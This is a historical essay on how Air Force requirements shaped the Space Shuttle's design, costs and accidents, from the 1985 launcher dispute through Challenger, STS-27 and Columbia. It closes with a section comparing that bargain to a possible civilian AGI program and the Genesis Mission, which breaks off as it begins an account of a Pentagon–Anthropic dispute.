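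Under the proposal, the Air Force would buy ten expendable rockets, each able to lift a Shuttle-sized satellite, and launch two a year from 1988 to 1992. It would still fly eight to ten missions a year on the Shuttle. Accounts differ on what the rockets were for. The Space Review's *Battle of the Titans (part 2)* describes them as a backup for three important Air Force payloads, all launched from Cape Canaveral, while an earlier article in The Space Review says they would launch about ten NRO payloads.

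### NASA's opposition and the settlement of 1985

NASA's administrator, James Beggs, was furious and, according to Aldridge, called the plan "only a ploy of the Air Force to abandon the Shuttle." NASA argued that if the military left, the cost of each flight would rise and civilian customers would leave too. This fear was reasonable given the Shuttle's fixed costs. NASA also pointed out that the Shuttle had never failed, a record no expendable rocket could match. The Air Force replied that even a reliable fleet would lose a quarter of its capacity if it lost one orbiter.

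The Air Force first hoped manufacturers would pay to develop the rocket and recover the money through sales. The OMB and Congress did not accept this, so the Air Force ran an ordinary competition. NASA entered two designs made from Shuttle parts. Aldridge writes that Air Force engineers found one, the SRB-X, uncontrollable during its climb. The other was far larger and more expensive than the Air Force needed. He also accuses NASA officials of pressing companies not to bid, based on his private conversations with contractors. He was NASA's main opponent in the dispute. In September 1984, however, an independent study by the National Research Council supported the Air Force's case for a second launcher.

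Martin Marietta won with an enlarged Titan, later named the Titan IV. NASA then asked for another year of joint study. The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Space Initiative* (1985), a memorandum that Weinberger sent to the president's national security adviser, explains why the Pentagon refused. Manufacturers would finish closing their production lines in 1986, so a year's delay would leave only NASA's designs to choose from. The Pentagon also questioned NASA's prices. Four earlier estimates for developing a vehicle like NASA's larger design had ranged from $850 million to $1.6 billion, and NASA was now offering to do it for less than $500 million.

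Aside from the Shuttle's faults, the Pentagon argued that expendable rockets were better for secrecy. Shuttle launches were highly visible, so using one to replace a warning or communications satellite during a crisis would show the Soviet Union that the old satellite was no longer working. Launching the replacement on an uncrewed rocket would reveal less.

Distrust between the agencies went beyond rockets. Thomas Maultsby, who represented the Pentagon in the talks on Shuttle prices and on NASA's proposed space station, told Spires that NASA gave different flight forecasts in the two sets of talks. In morning meetings on prices, its officials forecast many flights to the station, which lowered the estimated cost of each flight. In afternoon meetings about the station, they forecast very few, which made the station look cheaper.

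Aldridge and Beggs reached an agreement on February 14, 1985, the date of Weinberger's memorandum, at a meeting hosted by the National Security Council staff. NASA accepted the Pentagon's plan to buy ten rockets. The Pentagon promised to take a third of the available Shuttle flights for the next ten years, however many rockets it flew. The agencies would work toward 24 Shuttle flights a year, agree on prices that encouraged military use, and study a successor to the Shuttle. Reagan put the terms into a directive on February 25.

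A third of 24 flights is eight, the low end of what the Air Force had already planned. The agreement therefore gave NASA a formal promise of business it already expected and gave the Air Force an alternative to the Shuttle. But it could not provide another way to launch the satellites that the NRO had designed for the Shuttle alone.

### The grounding after Challenger

Challenger broke up on January 28, 1986, and the Shuttle did not fly again until September 29, 1988. The next military mission came that December, more than three years after the previous one. The grounding delayed the NRO's satellites that could launch only on the Shuttle.

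Expendable rockets did not fill the gap at first. A Titan 34D had failed in August 1985, and another exploded just above its pad at Vandenberg in April 1986. The Space Review says the 1985 failure destroyed a KENNEN, while Spires says it was a HEXAGON. KENNEN is more likely, since the NRO had only one HEXAGON left, which the April explosion destroyed. That explosion also damaged the only pad that could launch KENNEN, at a time when the country had a single reconnaissance satellite in orbit. The Titan 34D did not return to service until late 1987, so the United States could not launch its largest satellites for about a year and a half.

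Aldridge's ten rockets could not have prevented this, because the first was not due until October 1988 and did not fly until June 1989. But his decision had kept a production line for large rockets open, so in the summer of 1986 the Air Force could add 13 Titan IVs to an existing order instead of starting again.

According to Spires, the Air Force estimated that the grounding would delay as many as 25 payloads and that the backlog would last until 1992. Launches of satellites for the Global Positioning System (GPS), the military's navigation network, resumed two years behind schedule. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Recovery in Space* (1988) reported that at least two dozen military satellites were still in storage in the summer of 1988. Aldridge, by then Secretary of the Air Force, told the magazine that the country had always met its national security needs because satellites in orbit had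 lasted far beyond their intended lives. His claim omits how close the reconnaissance program came to having no satellites in orbit.

### The return to expendable rockets

The Air Force rebuilt its supply with four types of rocket. Spires gives the following launch dates and prices, with the Titan prices in 1986 dollars.

| Rocket | Main military cargo | First launch | Price per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
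| Titan II (converted missile) | Weather and small intelligence satellites | September 1988 | $43 million |
| Delta II | GPS satellites | February 1989 | $40 million |
| Titan IV | Missile-warning, communications and reconnaissance satellites | June 1989 | $142–211 million |
| Atlas II | Communications satellites | December 1991 | $45 million planned, nearly double in practice |

The full cost of restarting production is hard to isolate because the Air Force would have paid for some launches anyway and had ordered the first Titan IVs before the accident. For a sense of scale, the 41 Titan IVs it eventually bought would have cost between $5.8 billion and $8.7 billion to launch at these rates. Other costs included storing satellites and redesigning them for a different rocket.

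Aldridge said in 1988 that launching a communications satellite on an Atlas II for less than $40 million saved $100 million compared with the Shuttle. The Atlas II cost nearly twice as much as planned, so the real saving was probably closer to $50 million. The Titan IV was a worse bargain, and The Space Review calls it "expensive and finicky" and not a significant improvement on the Shuttle.

NASA's decisions after the accident gave the military further reasons to leave. NASA cut its planned maximum from 24 flights a year to 14 and, as David reports, canceled almost all the improvements meant to increase the Shuttle's lift, because they reduced safety. It also canceled plans to carry the Centaur upper stage. Without Centaur, the Shuttle could send only 5,100 pounds to the high orbit used by many communications and warning satellites, while the Titan IV could send 10,000.

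In February 1987 a new Pentagon policy ended the Shuttle's status as the military's primary launcher. The Air Force canceled the separate control center it had been planning in Colorado for military Shuttle flights and moved 18 of its 36 Shuttle payloads to expendable rockets. The other 18 stayed because converting them would have cost too much and taken too long, so the eight military flights between 1988 and 1992 mostly cleared the backlog.

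Aldridge expected the military to continue with three or four flights a year for research that needed a crew, but its last dedicated mission flew in December 1992. The Pentagon did use the Shuttle after that, notably in February 2000 for a radar survey of the Earth's surface that its mapping agency ran jointly with NASA. The Shuttle, whose design Air Force requirements had shaped, flew until July 2011 (NASA, 2011), more than 18 years after the last dedicated military mission.

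### What the Shuttle used of its specifications

The Shuttle flew 135 missions, and the table compares what they used with what the Air Force had required.

| Requirement | Specified | Greatest known use |
|---|---|---|
| Return after one orbit | From a polar launch at Vandenberg | None |
| Polar orbit | 40,000 pounds of cargo | None; highest inclination 62° |
| Cross-range | 1,100 nautical miles | Less than 500 needed for a planned landing on the nearest pass |
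| Cargo weight, launched due east | 65,000 pounds | About 50,200 pounds |
| Payload bay length | 60 feet | About 57 feet |
| Payload bay width | 15 feet | More than 14 feet |

No crew made a once-around flight, planned or emergency. The shortest completed missions lasted just over two days. STS-36 came closest to a polar orbit, with an inclination of 62 degrees, but it launched from Florida and could have landed without the full cross-range.

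The cross-range a Shuttle needed can be calculated from the same geometry that produced the 1,100-mile figure. A Shuttle returning from the International Space Station was in an orbit inclined at 51.6 degrees. Between one orbit and the next, the Earth's rotation moved Cape Canaveral about 840 nautical miles at right angles to the plane of that orbit, so the nearest pass was never more than about 420 miles away. For STS-36, which landed at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the same calculation gives a maximum of roughly 450 miles.

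These distances are close to the 400 miles that NASA had considered sufficient in 1969. Crews sometimes flew farther, choosing a more distant pass to suit the weather or the landing time. High cross-range was useful because it often gave a crew two chances to land at the same base on successive orbits. A Shuttle with NASA's original cross-range would more often have had to wait or land elsewhere, but it could still have flown these missions.

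The cargo limits came closer to full use. The heaviest known payload was the Chandra X-ray telescope, which Columbia launched in July 1999. With the Air Force's Inertial Upper Stage attached, it was about 57 feet long and weighed about 50,200 pounds, or 77 percent of the specified 65,000. The weights of the intelligence satellites remain secret, but none can have reached 65,000 pounds, because the orbiters could not lift that much.

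Other civilian payloads made more use of the bay's width than of its length. The Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990, was 43.5 feet long and 14 feet across. The American laboratory on the space station was also 14 feet across but 28 feet long, and the main Japanese laboratory was slightly wider and about 37 feet long. None would have fitted the 12-by-40-foot bay that NASA considered in 1971, or the OMB's smaller one. NASA's compromise of 14 by 45 feet was long enough for all three but left no clearance at the sides. NASA had originally wanted the 15-foot width for building a space station, and it used the bay for that purpose nearly 30 years later.

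The 60-foot payload bay also helped with the space station. Some sections of the station's metal framework were about 45 feet long, and the airlock and docking port took up much of the remaining space. With a shorter bay, NASA would have had to divide the framework into smaller pieces and make more flights.

But uncrewed rockets could also launch large cargo. Russia launched its own main station modules on expendable rockets. The Titan IV had a nose section 16.7 feet wide, and its improved version could lift 49,000 pounds into low orbit, almost the weight of the Shuttle's heaviest known cargo. Hubble gained more from the astronauts, who visited it five times between 1993 and 2009 to repair and improve it.

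## What the requirements cost in money and safety, 1981–2011

The Shuttle never used some of the capabilities that the military had required, but NASA still had to build, maintain and launch a vehicle designed to provide them. The Shuttle cost far more to fly than NASA had promised, and two accidents destroyed orbiters and killed 14 astronauts. The military requirements contributed to the cost and the danger, as did the limit on development spending, NASA's own forecasts, and technology that nobody had flown before.

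### Promised and actual costs

NASA told the White House that a Shuttle flight would cost $7.7 million. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a flight cost more than $140 million by 1985, or $52.9 million in 1971 dollars, which was almost seven times what NASA had told the White House. Most of the other figures in the table come from the same report.

| Measure | NASA's plan | Result |
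|---|---|---|
| Cost per flight, 1971 dollars | $7.7 million | $52.9 million in 1985 |
| Time to prepare an orbiter between flights | 10 working days | 67 days on average by the end of 1985 |
| Flights per year | 50 | 9 in the best year, 1985 |
| Development cost, 1971 dollars | $5.15 billion | $5.9 billion |
| First launch | March 1978 | April 1981 |
| Use of each orbiter | 100 flights in 10 years | Columbia was on its 28th flight after 22 years |

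NASA's serious failure was in the cost of flying the Shuttle. Development cost only 15 percent more than estimated, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered a small overrun for so complex a program. Robert Thompson, the Shuttle's former program manager, told the Board in 2003 that NASA had also asked for a reserve of $1 billion and 18 months, but that the OMB accepted the basic estimate and refused the reserve.

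The promised cost of $7.7 million per flight was doubtful from the start. The Board pairs it with a development cost of $5.15 billion, but the two figures come from different estimates. In December 1971, NASA estimated $7.7 million per flight for a Shuttle that would cost $5.5 billion to develop. The March 1972 estimate for solid boosters lowered the development cost to $5.15 billion but raised the cost per flight to $10.4 million. The 1985 cost per flight was about five times that estimate.

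Thompson testified that the early figures also left out expenses that every design would have shared, such as the control center, because they were meant for comparing designs. "They were never real," he said. He had not believed in 50 flights a year either, and had never expected more than 10 or 12. He was speaking three decades later and defending his own program, but the plans for the external tank factory support him on the flight rate, since NASA left room for it to grow to 24 tanks a year and each flight used up a tank.

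Pielke and Radford Byerly, both of the University of Colorado, calculated in a *Nature* article that the United States spent more than $192 billion on the Shuttle from 1971 to 2010, in 2010 dollars (Pielke 2011, *Space Shuttle Costs*). That is about $1.5 billion per flight, or $1.2 billion counting only from 1982, which leaves out most of the development. By Pielke's inflation figures, the promised $7.7 million per flight would be about $34 million in 2010 dollars.

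His yearly figures show that NASA's spending depended little on the number of flights. In 1997 the Shuttle flew eight times and the program cost $4.1 billion in 2010 dollars, or about $520 million per flight. In 1999 it flew three times and cost $3.9 billion, or about $1.3 billion per flight. NASA spent $5.0 billion in 2004, when no Shuttle flew. The comparison is slightly rough because the spending is by budget year and the flights are by calendar year.

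These figures also suggest that the low flight rate caused much of the cost overrun. If NASA had flown 50 times on its 1997 budget, with the extra flights costing nothing, each flight would have cost about $83 million, less than a tenth of the actual average but still more than double the promised cost. Pielke said in Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011) that the flight rate was where NASA "really fell short."

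The Shuttle's flight rate was low before the Challenger accident because the orbiters took too long to prepare. There was no shortage of customers. At the end of 1985 NASA had 44 orders for commercial launches waiting, partly because it charged $42 million for a launch that cost it more than three times as much. The military's slow move to the Shuttle therefore can't explain why it flew nine times that year instead of 50. The military's departure mattered more later. Edward Aldridge had expected the Pentagon to keep buying three or four flights a year. Four more flights in 1997 would have lowered the average cost per flight from about $520 million to $345 million at best, if the fleet could have managed them.

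In December 1971, NASA estimated the cost per flight at $7.7 million for the full-sized Shuttle, with its large payload bay, and $6.6 million for the OMB's small one. If the real costs had kept the same proportion, the small Shuttle would have cost about $1.03 billion per flight instead of $1.2 billion. The true difference may have been greater, because NASA had an interest in making the large Shuttle look economical. But for the payload bay to be the main reason for the cost, its share would have to be far larger than anyone estimated at the time. The Air Force also spent money at Vandenberg, which Pielke's total does not appear to include.

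### Cross-range and the tiles

The Board accepted the usual account, which Thompson disputed, that the 1,100-mile cross-range required large delta wings and a more robust thermal protection system. NASA therefore needed thicker tiles and had more surface to cover and inspect.

The extra tile work is harder to measure. An orbiter with small wings would still have needed protection on its nose, belly and sides, and the 60-foot payload bay made the orbiter's body longer. Thicker tiles add weight but little work, because technicians have to shape, attach and check each tile whatever its thickness. The workload depends mostly on the number of tiles, and Columbia had about 30,000.

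Much of the number of tiles was due to the material itself. Milton Silveira, who helped run the orbiter's design in Houston, told the Board that the 12-inch tiles kept cracking in half during tests, so he suggested making them six inches across. Four six-inch tiles cover the area of one 12-inch tile. This change was unrelated to cross-range and would have multiplied the number of tiles on an orbiter of any shape.

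The tiles helped delay the Shuttle's first flight. In March 1979 NASA moved Columbia from its factory in California to Florida with 24,000 tiles in place, to appear on schedule. Workers installed the rest there, and problems with the tiles and the main engines kept Columbia on the ground for two more years. Heppenheimer, whom the Board quotes, attributes one year of the Shuttle's three-year delay to the tiles, one to the engines and one to budget cuts. Columbia lost 16 tiles on its first flight, and another 148 were damaged.

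Debris added to the repairs. Major General John Barry, a member of the Board, said the orbiter came back from most flights with 50 to 100 impact marks. Some came from debris on the runway, but others came from ice and insulation that fell off the external tank and boosters during launch. An orbiter mounted beside its tank would have been exposed to this launch debris with any kind of wing.

The long preparation time had several causes. The Board's history attributes it to maintenance in general, including work on the main engines, and Thompson said the engines had worried him more than anything else when the program began. The military requirements also demanded more of the engines, since NASA had raised their planned thrust in January 1971 for a heavier vehicle and heavier payloads. The cross-range requirement added to the work on the tiles, but without it NASA would still have had to inspect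 a fragile heat shield and three demanding engines after every flight.

### Solid boosters and the loss of Challenger

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, on the program's 25th flight. A presidential commission chaired by former Secretary of State William Rogers found that a joint in the right-hand solid booster had failed. According to the Board's summary, the commission concluded that the engineers who worked with the joint did not understand its design well and that NASA had not tested it adequately.

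The Shuttle was the first crewed spacecraft to use solid boosters, which NASA had chosen to save development money. Its designers knew that a booster failure would destroy the vehicle. Thompson said they therefore required the boosters to withstand twice the expected load, compared with the factor of 1.25 or 1.4 that the Air Force typically used for its missiles, but this margin could not protect the crew from a leaking joint.

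The Air Force's requirements are only indirectly linked to this booster joint. The Air Force did not ask for solid boosters, and neither cross-range nor a California launch site required them. The payload requirement made the Shuttle heavier and more expensive, which left less of the OMB's $5.5 billion for boosters. But the decision to save money on development came from the OMB's limit and NASA's choices within it.

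The commission also blamed decisions that NASA made long after the design was complete. The night before the launch, NASA officials and a contractor argued over whether to fly in the cold forecast for the next day, and more senior managers never learned of the argument. The commission found that NASA had gradually accepted more risk and that its safety program had been largely silent. Thompson thought someone should have formally reported the leaking joints to the program manager long before, because the gas was escaping toward the external tank.

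Pressure for frequent flights made such problems easier to tolerate. NASA had declared the Shuttle operational in July 1982, after four flights. According to the Board, NASA rushed because it wanted approval for a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle was still in development, and because it wanted to compete with Ariane, a new European rocket, for commercial satellites. George Jeffs, who had run the orbiter work at Rockwell, told the Board that he had objected because engineers were still learning how the vehicle behaved.

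Military customers added to the pressure, since NASA had promised them about a third of its 24 planned flights a year. But they also gave NASA a reason for caution, because the Air Force was already buying other rockets when Challenger was lost. The commission's findings point more clearly to NASA's effort to show that the Shuttle was a routine and economical way to reach space as a source of the pressure. NASA had needed the military's satellites to make that claim in 1971, so its bargain with the military helped create a schedule that the orbiters could not meet.

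### The secret flight of STS-27

The Air Force's secrecy rules caused a different kind of danger on December 2, 1988, when Atlantis took off with a classified satellite on the second flight after the Challenger accident. About 85 seconds after launch, insulation from the nose of the right-hand booster broke off and struck the orbiter. NASA's mission page, *STS-27*, still lists the launch weight and orbital altitude as classified.

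The next day, mission control asked the crew to inspect the orbiter's right side with a camera on its robot arm. Robert Gibson, the commander, remembered looking at the picture and thinking, "we are going to die." His crewmate Mike Mullane wrote in a memoir that hundreds of tiles seemed to be damaged and at least one was missing. The marks ran toward the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, and the crew could not tell whether the debris had broken any of them.

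Harwood (2009), in *Legendary commander tells story of shuttle's close call*, reconstructs what happened next from interviews and Mullane's book. The mission's secrecy rules barred the crew from sending television pictures to the ground. Wayne Hale, a flight director who later managed the Shuttle program, recalled a long negotiation with the "customer," the satellite's owner, before controllers could see any video. The compromise was an encrypted transmission of grainy pictures, about one frame every three seconds.

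Engineers on the ground decided that the marks were "lights and shadows" and told the crew that the damage was no worse than on other flights. They did not explain why. Gibson did not believe them, but he didn't press the point because he wanted to avoid a long argument over the radio. He learned of the "lights and shadows" explanation only after landing. AmericaSpace's *‘Dying All Tensed-Up’* (2018) also reports that encryption slowed the images, though it relies partly on the same memoir.

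The damage was the worst any Shuttle had yet survived. NASA's *STS-27R OV-104 Orbiter TPS Damage Review Team Summary Report* (1989) counted 707 marks, 298 of them more than an inch across. Only two of those larger marks were on the left side. On earlier flights the right side had averaged about eight such marks. One tile near the nose had come off, and Harwood reports that re-entry partly melted the thick metal plate beneath it. If the missing tile had been in a slightly different place, the heat might have burned through.

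The review gives some reason for caution about the crew's memories. It records that the astronauts saw about two dozen damaged areas from orbit, some covering several tiles, which is less dramatic than the hundreds Mullane recalled. However, it also says the crew thought the runway inspection matched what they had seen.

Secrecy clearly made the engineers' judgment worse, since they mistook real damage for shadows in the poor encrypted pictures. Its effect on the crew's chances is less certain, because Atlantis carried no tile repair tools and the crew had no practiced way to reach the damage. Gibson thought NASA might have changed the orbiter's path or angle during re-entry, but nobody knew whether that would help. He also blamed himself for not telling Houston that the damage was serious enough to justify sending unencrypted pictures.

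The review team found a general lack of awareness of how easily debris could damage the tiles. It recommended that NASA reconsider its design standards for debris from every part of the Shuttle, and it singled out the external tank for improvement, 14 years before a piece of insulation from an external tank caused the loss of Columbia.

### Foam and the loss of Columbia

Columbia launched on a civilian research flight on January 16, 2003. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the front edge of the left wing near its eighth carbon panel. When the orbiter re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, superheated air entered through the hole the foam had made and melted the wing's aluminum structure, causing the orbiter to break up 16 minutes before its planned landing.

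The hole was in one of the few places where the orbiter could not tolerate damage. Thompson told the Board about a wind tunnel test in which a heating element broke apart and knocked about 70 percent of the tiles off a test panel. The aluminum underneath reached 300 or 400 degrees Fahrenheit instead of the expected 200, but it held. The innermost layer of a broken tile often stayed attached and gave some protection. The carbon panels on the wing's front edge had no such backup, and the designers knew that a fracture there would destroy the orbiter. This difference helps explain how Atlantis survived 707 marks in 1988 when one hole destroyed Columbia.

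NASA had tried to prevent impacts instead of building a wing that could survive them. Its specification allowed nothing to come off the forward part of the tank. Barry said the orbiter's specification allowed for an impact energy of only 0.006 foot-pounds. Thompson described the foam as a three-pound mass moving at 700 feet per second. That is about 23,000 foot-pounds of energy, nearly four million times the allowance. Thompson said that if NASA had required the front edge to withstand such an impact, it might have had to abandon the program.

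The designers also had no plan for a damaged orbiter in space. They discussed repairs in orbit, but never seriously, by Thompson's account. During the first flight NASA used Air Force equipment to inspect Columbia from a distance, so military involvement could help inspections as well as hinder them. Thompson said NASA had wanted advance warning of a problem but could have done little about it.

The foam reached the wing because the orbiter hung beside a large insulated tank. There were technical as well as cost arguments for that arrangement. Thompson called the throwaway tank probably the best decision in the whole design, since extremely cold fuel would have been very hard to store inside a winged vehicle. The Air Force's requirements affected the size of the tank and the shape of the wing, but they were not the reason the orbiter was mounted beside the tank.

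### Would a smaller orbiter have been safer?

A smaller orbiter would have been a smaller target for falling debris. It would have needed a smaller tank, with less foam to shed, and shorter wings, with fewer carbon panels than the 22 on each of Columbia's. Those changes might have made a fatal impact less likely, but the danger would have remained as long as the orbiter hung beside the tank. The smaller versions that NASA and the OMB discussed in December 1971 appear to have kept that arrangement.

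The case for straight wings is weaker. A delta wing's front edge sweeps back along the body, so it is longer than that of a straight wing with the same span, and debris can hit it in more places. Max Faget's short, steep re-entry would also have given hot air less time to damage the structure. But a swept edge runs cooler than a straight one, so a hole in a straight wing might have let in hotter air. The straight-wing orbiter might have avoided Columbia's accident, but it might also have crashed because of the dangerous stall that worried Alfred Draper and that George Ware reported from wind tunnel tests.

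A smaller payload bay might have done more to prevent Challenger's accident, because it would have left money for liquid boosters instead of solid ones. In December 1971, NASA estimated that a small Shuttle would cost about $800 million less to develop than the full-sized one. By March 1972 estimates, pump-fed liquid boosters would have added about $730 million to the cost of the full-sized Shuttle compared with solid ones. On those figures, NASA could have developed a small Shuttle with liquid boosters for about $5.1 billion, below the OMB's limit of $5.5 billion.

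Liquid boosters have no segment joints of the kind that failed, and a crew or computer can shut them down. But the OMB wanted a smaller Shuttle to save money, so it would probably have lowered the spending limit too. Its own proposal was for $4.7 billion, which by the same calculation was too little for liquid boosters. With less weight to lift, NASA might instead have used the Titan's existing solid boosters, which had a flight record but were also built in segments and could not be shut down.

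The clearest way to reduce the danger to astronauts, whatever the orbiter's shape, was to fly them only on missions that needed a crew. Most satellites needed one only because NASA and the Pentagon had decided to launch them on the Shuttle. The OMB's plan would have left the largest satellites on the uncrewed Titan III. In 1988 the crew of Atlantis risked their lives to deliver a satellite, although satellites had been reaching orbit without astronauts for 30 years.

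All these alternatives exist only as cost estimates, model tests and engineers' opinions. NASA might have introduced other flaws in a smaller Shuttle, and the managers who accepted leaking joints and falling foam would also have run it. The evidence supports only the claim that a smaller vehicle flying fewer missions would probably have exposed fewer people to danger.

### Competing explanations for the failure

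The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that a Shuttle "designed to be all things to all people" was inherently riskier than one with more realistic goals. The Board listed the conflicting demands as a large payload, high cross-range, low development costs, and even lower operating costs. The military contributed most directly to the first two. But the Board judged the greatest mistake to be NASA's promise of a vehicle that could fly many times a year, almost on demand.

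The Board did not test its claim about complexity against a simpler design. It reported that all rockets fail on between 2 and 5 percent of their flights, whatever their country or basic design. The Shuttle had lost two orbiters in 113 flights by then, or 1.8 percent, so its complexity did not make it less reliable than other launchers. Many of those other rockets carried only satellites, so their failures usually killed no one, but the Shuttle carried people on every flight and gave them no means of escape. NASA had accepted this because it believed that the Shuttle would be far safer than any other spacecraft.

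John Logsdon, the historian on the Board, had made a related argument in *Science* in May 1986, four months after the Challenger accident. His article, "The Space Shuttle Program: A Policy Failure?", traced the Shuttle's problems largely to the compromises of 1971 and 1972 that won approval from the White House and Congress. He argued that the decision itself was poor because the government committed to a design that could not meet the goals it had set. The Board's agreement with Logsdon is not independent confirmation, since most of the information in its account of that decision comes from his article. The Board went further than Logsdon by giving NASA's later management and safety culture as much weight as the physical cause of Columbia's loss.

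The evidence for blaming the budget is strong in the case of the boosters. The OMB's limit ruled out liquid boosters for the full-sized Shuttle, and the Board thought such savings made the vehicle more dangerous and more expensive to run. The limit does less to explain why the Shuttle had no escape system, since one would have fit within it. Thompson denied that a larger budget would have produced a better Shuttle. He believed the original plan for two winged, fully reusable vehicles would have cost more per flight than the Shuttle NASA built and might have ended the program.

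The Shuttle's immature technology would have caused trouble under any budget. It was the first reusable spacecraft, the first with wings, and the first with a reusable heat shield and reusable high-pressure hydrogen engines. Its first orbital flight carried a crew. Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011), summarizing a radio report, attributes the high cost to the technology of the time, the size of the vehicle and compromises that made it more complex. It adds that 35,000 people serviced and maintained the fleet. The Air Force requirements affected the size and complexity, but any reusable orbiter of the 1970s would have needed new engines and a new heat shield.

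Thompson's testimony does not fully fit any of these accounts. If, as he claimed, NASA built the vehicle it wanted, the military would bear little of the blame and NASA would bear more. But NASA had won approval for the Shuttle with the cost and flight figures he dismissed, and it had sought to launch the military's satellites to make the flight forecast look possible.

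## The Shuttle bargain as a model for a civilian AGI program, 2024–2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or exceed people at every kind of intellectual work. In mid-2025 private companies were doing most AGI development with little government oversight, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of how to reduce the risks if the US government took direct control of it. A civilian agency running a government AGI program might need military support, as NASA did for the Shuttle.

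*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* defines a government-led project as one in which the government decides when to start and stop developing an AI system and acquires the finished model. At a workshop described in the paper, six professional forecasters and five AI policy specialists estimated the chance that such a project would produce the first AI able to speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States built it by 2035. Their average estimate was 34 percent, with an uncertainty range of 11 to 61 percent. They gave a 46 percent chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control a government-led project and a 54 percent chance that a civilian department would. Combined with the 34 percent estimate, this implies about an 18 percent chance that the first such AI would come from a civilian-run project. Discussion barely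 changed anyone's estimate, so the numbers mostly reflect what the participants already believed.

### Proposals for a national program

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program to race to AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the secret, Army-run effort that built the atomic bomb. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, this was the commission's top recommendation and included a role for the Pentagon.

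Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, opposed that model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025), they proposed a public, civilian-led program like Apollo. They wrote that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of annual U.S. GDP, or about $100 billion today. Their program would pay for AI safety research, more electricity generation, and civilian uses such as education and health care. It would also serve the military, for example by building up data for both civilian and defense applications. They acknowledged that so large a program might seem unrealistic while the administration was shrinking the government, but did not explain who in Congress would vote for it.

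The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the usual precedents in this debate, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, adds the program that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The army ran the Manhattan Project, so nobody had to bargain for military support, and Apollo began with a presidential commitment and a growing budget. NASA had neither when it was planning the Shuttle in 1969, so it turned to the military for users and political support. A civilian AGI agency without a firm commitment from the president could also need the military's backing.

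John Polonis, a lawyer and writer, compared the Shuttle with AI in *Explosive Pentagon Contracts* (Polonis, 2026). Before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the solid boosters, recommended a delay and managers overruled them. Polonis saw the same danger in the Pentagon's pressure on AI companies to drop safety limits. His comparison is about silencing a contractor's warnings, not the Air Force's design requirements. No author appears to have applied the bargain over those requirements to an AGI program, so that comparison is an inference from the Shuttle's history.

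### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform from the government's scientific data and its laboratories' supercomputers. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), directs the department to train scientific models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The mission is a civilian-led AI program with military uses, but it is not an AGI program, since its models are for particular sciences.

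The order likens the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, includes "national security sites" among its resources, and requires the platform to follow classification rules. The order's six priority fields, which include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, are not specifically military. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) lists the safety of the nuclear stockpile and "defense-ready" materials among the mission's goals. Brandon Williams, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, said in a Department of Energy statement that AI would strengthen its deterrents. Senior officials expected to use the Defense Department's scientific data, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*.

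Defense agencies are therefore users of the mission and suppliers of data. But the order does not require the Pentagon to pay for the platform or approve its design. The mission's most obvious military customer, the NNSA, is part of the Department of Energy, so the Secretary of Energy can settle disputes between the two, whereas NASA had to negotiate with a separate and more powerful department. The mission still depends on Congress for money, since the order makes its work "subject to available appropriations." If Congress were reluctant to fund it, the Department of Energy would have the same reason NASA had to seek more military users, who might bring votes with them.

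### The bargain in five steps

The table breaks the Shuttle case into five steps and gives a possible counterpart for each in a civilian AGI program.

| Step | The Shuttle | A civilian AGI program |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor needs a patron | NASA needed military satellites to support its flight forecast, and allies in Congress | An agency needs defense users to justify the cost of its computers, and allies to protect its budget |
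| The patron has alternatives | The Air Force could keep using the Titan III | The Pentagon can buy models from several companies |
| The patron sets terms for forecast needs but does not pay for development | A 60-foot payload bay and 1,100 nautical miles of cross-range | Classified deployment, no usage limits, priority access to computing power, secret evaluations |
| The sponsor fixes the design early | NASA settled the orbiter's size and wings by 1972, nine years before it flew | The agency builds secure data centers and signs long contracts before it knows which uses will matter |
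| The patron leaves | The military returned to expendable rockets after 1986 | The military switches to a private model or builds its own |

The four AI terms in the third row would burden the sponsoring agency in different ways. To run a model on secret networks, the agency would need separate computers and staff with security clearances. Removing usage limits would cost the Pentagon nothing, but it would leave the agency responsible for a model that the military might use in ways its developers thought unsafe. Priority access would let the military use the model ahead of others in a crisis, much as President Carter's 1978 directive gave national security missions priority on the Shuttle. Civilian users would then have to wait unless the agency had spare computers.

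If the military kept an evaluation's questions or results secret, an agency might retrain its model to pass the evaluation without being able to tell the public why. NASA had the same difficulty explaining the orbiter's cross-range.

The more a military patron pays toward a program, the more its departure costs everyone else. Training a model costs about the same however much the model is used, just as keeping the Shuttle ready to fly cost about the same however often it flew. If the military covers a share s of the fixed costs and then leaves, everyone else's bill for those costs rises by a fraction s/(1 − s). The increase would be 11 percent if the military had paid a tenth, and 50 percent if it had paid a third, which was roughly its expected share of Shuttle traffic. An agency could therefore survive losing a small military customer much more easily than losing the one that justified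 its budget.

The patron can also find it hard to leave. The NRO gave up its alternatives by designing satellites that only the Shuttle could launch. A military that built its planning systems around one agency's model might become just as dependent.

### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic partly tests this pattern. Anthropic is a private company, not a civilian agency, but it faced a military customer that had alternatives and wanted broader terms. Most of this account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the two resulting lawsuits.

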